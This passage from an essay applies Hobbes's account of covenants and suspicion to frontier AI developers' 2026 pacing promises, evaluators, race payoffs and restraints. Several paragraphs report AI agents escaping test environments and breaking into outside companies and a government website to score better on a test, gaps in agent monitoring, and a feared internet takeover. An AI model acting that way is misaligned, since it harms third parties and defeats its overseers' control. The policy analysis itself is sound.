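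Häggström was reacting mainly to another promise in the same essay, that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research aimed at making future models more capable. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept this up, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026) use the AI Futures Project's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and find that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. By these estimates, the waiting period is worth more than the six-week delay. But Amodei describes it as an experiment, so for now Anthropic has offered only words, though the evaluators inside the company could verify whether it keeps them.

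He also wants the law to require all frontier developers to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days at first. Gould and Bostock find that 60 days would gain about four months, because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which would be only slightly worse. In September, Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two.

Lifland would prefer a much larger first step. He argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing. A pause would be a far more convincing signal than a smaller step, but also far riskier if China used the time to catch up. Amodei rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable".

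Rivals had little time to respond before 5 December. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI wanted to pace as well, and Dearnaley thinks safety problems had already slowed OpenAI by about as much that autumn. Rivals would learn less about OpenAI's intentions from a delay forced by such problems than from one it had chosen. The test for Google, Meta and SpaceXAI will be what they do while Anthropic's next model is delayed. If one of them uses those weeks to pull ahead, it breaks no covenant, but Anthropic would have less reason to go first again.

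### What an evaluator could tell a rival

In the comments on StanislavKrym's post, Archimedes asks whether anyone can tell the delay from an ordinary pause between training runs. Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one model and be using the time for that model's later training. Jacob Young replies that such a deception would be so flagrant that someone inside the company would expose it. That may be right, but a competitor would be unwise to rely heavily on an unknown employee being brave enough to do so.

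Embedded evaluators with access like an employee's could give a better answer. They could see when Anthropic had planned to start the run, whether it started early, and what it did with the computing power in the meantime. They could also check whether researchers used a new model during the 14-day wait, which nobody outside the company could observe, and report incidents that the company had preferred not to disclose.

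A rival would learn only what the evaluators were free to publish. Anthropic cut material from METR's study of the company's research, and the same difficulty will recur with training schedules and methods. To avoid it, the evaluators could publish only a conclusion, such as that no pretraining of the next model took place before January. The rival would then have to trust the evaluators instead of Anthropic.

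They would also need to report quickly. If they took three months to publish, a six-week delay would be over before any rival knew it was genuine.

Evaluators cannot observe what Anthropic will decide next year. Similarly, Ann's cousin can see that Ben's cattle are in their own field this morning, but not whether he will leave them there in spring. Anthropic's officers could revise its policy even if evaluators found nothing wrong with its current practices. Evaluators also cannot settle whether a model is safe enough, because the science of assessing these risks is too immature to avoid contested judgments, as Lifland says of government decisions to block models.

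Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The comparison is helpful but overstates the evaluators' power, because a bank supervisor works for an authority that can punish the bank. METR can't punish Anthropic, and under a purely voluntary arrangement the company could end METR's access. That weakness has one advantage for rivals, since everyone would notice if Anthropic sent the evaluators away, and Hobbes would probably accept this as the kind of new fact that can justify suspicion.

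The arrangement also works in only one direction, since evaluators at Anthropic may reassure OpenAI about Anthropic but tell Anthropic nothing about OpenAI. For Anthropic to get the same assurance, OpenAI would have to admit evaluators too, which is presumably why Amodei wants the law to require every frontier developer to do so.

### New reasons for suspicion

During the same months, developers also gained new reasons to distrust one another. Hobbes looks for a new sign that the other party does not mean to perform, but a person may also fail because she can't perform. If Ann breaks her leg on Sunday, Ben has good reason to doubt that she will work in his field the following week, but no reason to think she has turned against him. He might ask her to send a hired man, but that would not be the obvious remedy if she had told her friends she never intended to come.

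The year's most alarming event seems closer to the broken leg. In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, equally misaligned, could take over the entire internet. Mascellino reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models entered outside systems without authorisation, and that Meta disclosed an incident of its own. Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) reports that, a week before the accord, OpenAI revealed that an agent had hacked an Australian government website during testing.

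These incidents show that the companies could not fully control their models. They give strong reason to doubt a promise that a model will stay inside its test environment, but much less reason to doubt a promise to delay a training run, which managers can keep by not starting it. OpenAI did pause its training after the Hugging Face intrusion. The companies had disclosed these incidents before they signed the accord, so none of them could cite the incidents as a new reason to abandon it.

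A developer that doubts its rivals' competence may still press ahead. To defend Anthropic's refusal to stop alone, Dearnaley imagines a developer that thinks things have about an 80% chance of going well if it builds advanced AI quickly, but only 60% if someone else does. By that estimate, stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely, even if every rival is sincere. But each developer can make this argument about itself, and they can't all be the most careful.

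Another report about OpenAI suggests unwillingness more than inability. Basu writes that on the day of the accord The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is accurate, they knew of a danger and chose not to act. A rival could reasonably think such managers less likely to accept a costly delay. Altman also said that OpenAI would put off selling shares until it could make safety decisions with confidence, which counts a little in its favour, though the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. In October METR reported gaps in the system OpenAI had used to monitor its own agents, but OpenAI had let METR look for them and has since widened the monitoring, so the gaps seem to reflect inability more than unwillingness.

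American suspicion of Chinese developers also grew. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, three US security agencies in September accused six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In November, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique during talks in July. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of service.

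If the accusation is true and the companies had accepted those terms, they took the outputs and then broke the conditions, much as the Foole would. That would be evidence that they are unwilling to keep one kind of promise, but weaker evidence that they would break a limit on training that Beijing had agreed to enforce, because they would then have to answer to their own government. Dearnaley suggests that American developers fear Chinese competition less now that they have made their models harder to distil, which would make it easier for them to slow down even if they trusted the Chinese companies no more than before.

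Anthropic has faced suspicion too. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute has accused its leaders of telling the public one thing and investors another. His charge is that Anthropic is unwilling to slow down, since a company that expects to profit from AI that improves itself has a motive to keep going. But his evidence is what Anthropic says about its plans, and the company has been fairly open about them. Amodei also says that AI development must slow down. A rival that doubts he means it can watch whether Anthropic keeps to its 14-day wait after its next model, when a competitor may be only weeks behind.

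## Which restraints suspicion of rivals releases

A developer with good reason to suspect its rivals may still have no excuse for dropping a particular restraint. A man who fears thieves may lock his barn, but his fear gives him no reason to stop sweeping his chimney, since a dirty chimney makes his own house more likely to burn and does nothing to stop thieves. So for each restraint we need to know what a developer would lose by keeping it when its rivals don't, and whether Hobbes would accept that loss as an excuse.

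### Whether losing a lead is ruin

Hobbes excuses people from acting on the laws of nature so that they can preserve themselves. In chapter 3 of *De Cive*, he compares a man who clings to things he doesn't need to a jagged stone that builders throw away because it takes up more room than it fills. Everyone else has to fight for what keeps them alive. If this man fights them for "superfluities", the war is his fault, because only he had no need to fight.

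A commercial lead looks like a superfluity. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic as a $1 trillion public company. If it fell to third place and lost half its value, it would still be worth $500 billion. It has also survived giving up part of a lead. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's statement that Anthropic first had its Mythos-class models in February but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", Amodei wrote. In November Anthropic still had the top-ranked model.

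Amodei said this in defense of his company, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thinks other considerations compelled Anthropic to act as it did in several of the cases Amodei listed. But a forced delay sets a company back as much as a chosen one, so the example still suggests that a developer can lose months without becoming prey.

Others think falling behind would be fatal. CEOInterviews' *Yoshua Bengio on AI competition* quotes Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, as saying that even for companies with well-meaning leaders the race is "a question of survival". Joe Benton agrees that competition makes every frontier company spend too little on safety because, as he writes in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), "the cost of falling behind is too high". Doescher's opinion column *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic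 to stay on top* (2026) argues that Anthropic cannot afford to lose its place in an effective oligopoly unless its revenue keeps accelerating. A critic whom Mowshowitz cites counts $500 billion in deals for computing power, and a company with obligations of that size can't easily shrink if its growth slows.

These are good reasons to think that a developer could go bankrupt by falling behind, but Hobbes did not have bankruptcy in mind. He does mean more than bare survival, since in chapter 14 of *Leviathan* he includes "the means of so preserving life as not to be weary of it". Even so, the staff of a bankrupt AI company would have little trouble finding other work. If the danger comes from what the company has agreed to spend, it resembles the trouble Ben would be in if he had mortgaged his farm to buy a fourth field, and his debts would not entitle him to Ann's grain.

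A developer might instead say that it would lose its influence on safety. Amodei argues that the "race to the top", in which good practices spread between companies, is much more effective when the company practising them is at the frontier. Anthropic went further after the White House accord, saying that "you can't do safety from second place". Mowshowitz reports that Amodei later agreed the company could have handled this better. In his November essay, Amodei concedes that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, which implies that a trailing developer keeps some of its influence.

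Hobbes was worried about a man who trusts his neighbours and is killed by them, and losing some influence over an industry's habits is a much smaller loss. The developer's best answer is that the two are connected, because if a careless rival wins and its AI kills a great many people, the careful developer's staff may be among them. Hobbes lets people judge for themselves what they need to do to stay alive, so on this argument the right of nature could cover keeping that influence. But the argument works only if the developer's presence in the race makes such a disaster less likely, and the developer can't show that by pointing to the customers it would lose.

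### How large a lead is secure

Hobbes allows distrustful people to subdue others until they see "no other power great enough to endanger" them. A developer with a secure lead has reached that point, so it can pause without putting itself in danger. Anthropic accepts much the same reasoning in Appendix A, where it promises to delay if it has a clear lead.

The developer's lead has to be at least as long as the delay plus the time it would need to notice a rival catching up and restart its own work. If it wants to delay for three months, and needs a month to notice and another to restart, it needs a lead of at least five months.

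In a passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. How long the leading developer can delay without losing its place therefore depends on its lead over its nearest rival. With a six-month lead over Chinese models, an American developer could delay for three months and stay ahead of them, but it might lose its place to another American company.

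If all the American developers delayed together, their nearest rivals outside the arrangement would be Chinese. With a six-month lead over those rivals, the American developers could all delay for three months and still be ahead, so distrust of China would be a weak excuse for refusing a short joint delay. It would be a better excuse if the lead were only two or three months, or if the delay lasted a year. Mowshowitz reads Amodei's essay as making a similar point, that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

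These calculations assume that rivals keep their present speed. If AI begins to do much of the research, a rival could double its speed while the leader waits and close a six-month gap in three months. To be safe for the same five months, the leader would then need a ten-month lead, measured at the rival's old pace.

The developer also has to decide how sure it must be of its lead before delaying, since it can't see its rivals' unreleased models. Suppose that delaying brings a safety benefit worth 1 if the lead is real, and a loss of 4 if a hidden rival overtakes it. If *e* is the chance that the lead is an illusion, delay is worthwhile when 1 − *e* is at least 4*e*. This means *e* can be at most 1/5, so the developer needs to be at least 80% sure of its lead.

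A developer would need less confidence to delay if it did so two weeks at a time and checked on its rivals before each extension. A mistake would then do less damage relative to the benefit, and if the damage and benefit were equal, being 50% sure would be enough. Anthropic's requirement of "clear evidence" is reasonable for a long delay but seems too strict for the first two weeks.

### When racing endangers the racer

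So far racing has looked like the safe choice for a developer that expects its rivals to race. It may not be safe if a race between two developers is likely to end in a disaster for both. Suppose a developer's payoffs are *R* = 10 if both sides hold back, *T* = 8 if it alone races, *S* = 0 if its rival alone races, and *P* = −1 if both race. Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. Restraint is then worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth

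8*p* − (1 − *p*) = 9*p* − 1.

Restraint is better than racing by *p* + 1, where *p* is the probability that the rival holds back. Its advantage is 2 if the rival is certain to hold back, 1.5 if the chances are even, and 1 if the rival is certain to race. Even well-founded suspicion of the rival therefore gives the developer no reason to race. Hobbes's laws of nature forbid self-destruction, so they would forbid the developer to race if racing would destroy its own people, which is a stronger objection than that the developer lacks an excuse.

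A developer might instead think that leaving a careless rival alone in front would be worse than competing with it. If this changes only *S*, from 0 to −2, the trust threshold becomes 1/3, and the developer should race if it gives its rival less than a one-in-three chance of holding back. Two developers could therefore agree about how dangerous a race is and how likely their rivals are to stop, but disagree about stopping because they disagree about whether *P* or *S* is worse.

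Amodei's case for staying at the frontier implies that *S* is worse. In his November essay he writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and that he believes AI can be built safely. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes a similar argument from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. The company calls its position "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier. The bet depends on powerful AI coming whether or not Anthropic builds it, and Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

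In a letter to AI researchers on 8 October, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) rejects the claim that the United States must reach self-improving AI before China does, and each company's claim that only it would use such AI morally. He rejects both because "neither country and none of the companies are prepared to build AI safely". If he is right, a careful winner would be little better than a careless one, and another competitor would mainly speed up the race. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) reproduces a similar statement that Anthropic warns of self-improving AI "yet races to build it first".

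Bengio was writing to employees, and leaving a company is different from stopping it. If the most careful researchers left and the company carried on, the race would be just as fast and possibly more dangerous. Bengio grants that employees have real reasons to stay, including access to information and resources that the public lacks, but he thinks safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough. He also has an interest here, because he founded the non-profit LawZero to build safer AI and invites these researchers to join such work.

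We can make the disagreement more precise with Dearnaley's figures from the comments on StanislavKrym's post. On those figures, there is an 80% chance that things go well if the careful developer wins and a 60% chance if its rival does. If the careful developer stops, the rival wins and the chance of disaster is 40%. If it races and has an even chance of winning, the chance of disaster is 30%, so it should race.

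But competition may also lead both companies to cut corners. If that raises the danger by 15 percentage points no matter who wins, racing carries a 45% chance of disaster, and the careful developer should stop. Racing and stopping are equally dangerous when competition adds 10 points. Anthropic therefore has to show not only that it is the most careful company, but also that the difference its care makes, multiplied by its chance of winning, is greater than the danger its competition adds.

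Nobody has measured either quantity. Benton worked on the problem from the inside, and his testimony suggests that competitive pressure is considerable. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that important staff who remained at Anthropic publicly endorsed the view that the companies may be racing towards catastrophe. Their decision to stay suggests that some of them think *S* is worse than *P*, but people also stay in jobs for other reasons.

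### Suspicion that a developer helped to cause

Suppose Ben steals some of Ann's sheep, and she calls in her brothers, who bring clubs. Ben then says he can't go to her field because she has become dangerous. He is right about the danger, but she became dangerous only because he robbed her.

Developers may be in a similar position. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* says that the companies describe themselves as locked in a race, as if someone else had locked them in. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's own race to superintelligence leads others to race. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI listed conduct that might alarm a rival, including $500 billion in computing deals, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and the end of Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow down. Amodei replied that the spending was ordinary business and began before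 he called for pacing, and that the company needed the flexibility.

His reply may clear Anthropic of hypocrisy, but rivals who saw the spending had a reason to hurry, whatever Anthropic's motive. If they did hurry, Anthropic can't treat their speed as proof that they would have raced anyway.

This affects the calculation as well as the blame. A developer deciding whether to slow down publicly needs to know how likely its rival is to follow, not how likely the rival is to slow down while the developer races. Suppose the rival would hold back 70% of the time if the developer slowed down first, but only 20% of the time otherwise. If the developer needs at least a 30% chance that the rival will hold back, it should slow down. If it relies on the 20% it has observed, it will race, and the rival will usually race too, which will seem to confirm the developer's suspicion.

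A developer could reply that the danger is now real, whoever started it. Hobbes partly supports this reply. In chapter 21 of *Leviathan*, he says that men who have committed a capital crime together may still join forces to defend themselves, because a guilty man may defend his life just as an innocent man may. Ben may therefore keep away from Ann's brothers. But Hobbes adds that an offer of pardon takes away the men's plea of self-defence. If Ann offers to send her brothers home once Ben returns the sheep, Ben can no longer use them as his excuse.

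By the same reasoning, a developer that had helped to start a race could protect itself until its rivals made a verifiable offer to slow down. After that, the fears it had caused would not excuse it for continuing to race. It might also have to make the first offer, since it knows better than anyone what its rivals are reacting to. Some people inside the companies seem to have forgotten that their rivals are reacting to them. Bengio's letter quotes Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, on an "atmosphere of almost resignation" among colleagues who accept that the race is happening. When other companies conclude that the race is happening, these colleagues are part of the evidence they see.

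### What a released developer must still do

Hobbes says in chapter 17 of *Leviathan* that where no power is great enough to keep people secure, every man "may lawfully rely on his own strength and art". But even people who may defend themselves have a duty to seek peace wherever there is hope of it. So having good reason to distrust its rivals does not by itself entitle a developer to keep training and leave diplomacy to governments.

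Several of Hobbes's laws describe what seeking peace involves and come close to requiring verification. In *De Cive*, Hobbes says that people who disagree about whether someone has broken a law must submit to a third party. Nobody may judge his own case, or one in which he hopes to profit from either side's victory. If the parties disagree about the facts, the arbiter must believe neither and rely on other witnesses. For developers, the equivalent would be inspectors who have no financial stake in any of the companies and can see for themselves whether a training run has stopped.

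One could object that the duty lapses when agreement is hopeless. Bengio recalls that in 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch offered to put the atomic bomb under international control, but that the plan failed within a year because neither side would leave the race first. Each wanted the other to perform first, since the United States wanted to keep its bombs until inspections were working and the Soviet Union wanted it to give them up before that.

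The prospects in 2026 are uncertain but not hopeless. Amodei praises the White House for steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents. In October, the scientists calling for an international AI regulator also asked for AI breaches to be made public (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). Work on verification also leaves a developer much less exposed than a pause does, because the developer can keep training in the meantime. Developers who distrust their rivals therefore have good reason to do this work rather than refuse it.

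A harder objection is that a company may ask for a common power on terms that suit it. PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that experts think the two companies are trying to win public favour and set their own safety rules. In October the press obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. Calvin complained that the bill would override significant parts of state law and make it extremely hard for the executive branch to block a developer's systems.

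*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino said the draft put the company's existing proposals into legislative language and left out some things Anthropic would eventually like to see in law. Mowshowitz was not persuaded, because the draft showed what Anthropic was prepared to ask for. But he strongly agreed when Amodei wrote in November that any federal bill should mainly be a floor and that states should be free to go further in most areas.

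A developer can fulfil its duty by asking for a common power, but under Hobbes's rule against judges who hope to profit, it is a bad judge of how strong that power should be. Its support would be more convincing if it backed rules that would restrain it while it was ahead.

### What developers owe the public

Suppose Ann and Ben agree not to dam the stream, and Ann dams it. Ben may now be free of his promise to her. But a miller downstream, who had no part in the agreement, also needs the water.

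Hobbes holds that a person can injure only someone with whom he has made a covenant or to whom he has given something. If a master tells his servant to take money to a third man and the servant doesn't, the third man suffers damage but only the master suffers an injury. By this reasoning, a developer that broke a pact to pause would injure the other developers but not the public, which had made no covenant with any of them.

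A rival's breach does not by itself settle what a developer owes the public, because the public broke no covenant. The developer may have duties to the public under state safety laws, ordinary negligence law, or those laws of nature that it can keep safely. Hobbes says that when someone breaks the law of the land, the magistrate, not the victim, decides the punishment, so one developer can't release another from such a law. Amodei takes a similar view of liability, arguing that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies that fail to take reasonable care.

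A rival's breach can still change what a developer ought to do. If the rival has begun a dangerous training run, continuing a pause may protect the public less than before. But to justify ending the pause, the developer needs an argument about the public's safety, not just proof that the rival cheated.

### Five restraints compared

Suspicion of rivals gives developers a much better excuse for dropping some of the restraints they have discussed than others. It is the weakest excuse for failing to secure model weights, because a developer that distrusts its rivals has more reason to stop them from stealing its work. Incident reporting brings embarrassment and perhaps legal trouble, but a developer can usually report what happened without explaining how to repeat it.

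Testing before release takes time, and delaying a release gives up revenue. Rivals may win customers meanwhile, but the developer can keep training its models and using them internally. It can also offer them to selected users, as Anthropic did with partners in cyber defence while it held back Mythos from general release.

Pausing training exposes a developer most, because rivals can catch up on the models themselves. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees away from work that advances the frontier, some of them to alignment projects. If a rival pulled ahead during the delay, Anthropic could move these employees back, but it could not recover the lost time.

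The table assumes that the developers are closely matched and have made no agreement. It covers only what suspicion of rivals can excuse, so a law or a duty to the public may still require the restraint.

| Restraint | Cost to the developer | Exposure to rivals | Suspicion needed for release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Staff time, embarrassment, possible legal trouble | Low, if the report leaves out technical details | No amount releases the developer from reporting; a risk of misuse may justify leaving out details |
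| Securing model weights | Engineering work and less convenient research | Less than none, since it prevents theft | No amount; suspicion is a reason to do more |
| Pre-release testing | Staff time and usually a short wait | Low, but higher the longer the tests take | Strong evidence of a threat to survival, and then only enough to shorten the tests |
| Delaying a release | Lost revenue and customers, perhaps for months | Moderate, since training can continue | Strong evidence that rivals will not wait and that the developer would lose more than sales |
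| Pausing training | Months of progress, and staff moved to other work | High, if close rivals continue | Reasonable doubt about a close rival may be enough if *S* is worse than *P*; no amount is enough if *P* is worse or the lead is secure |
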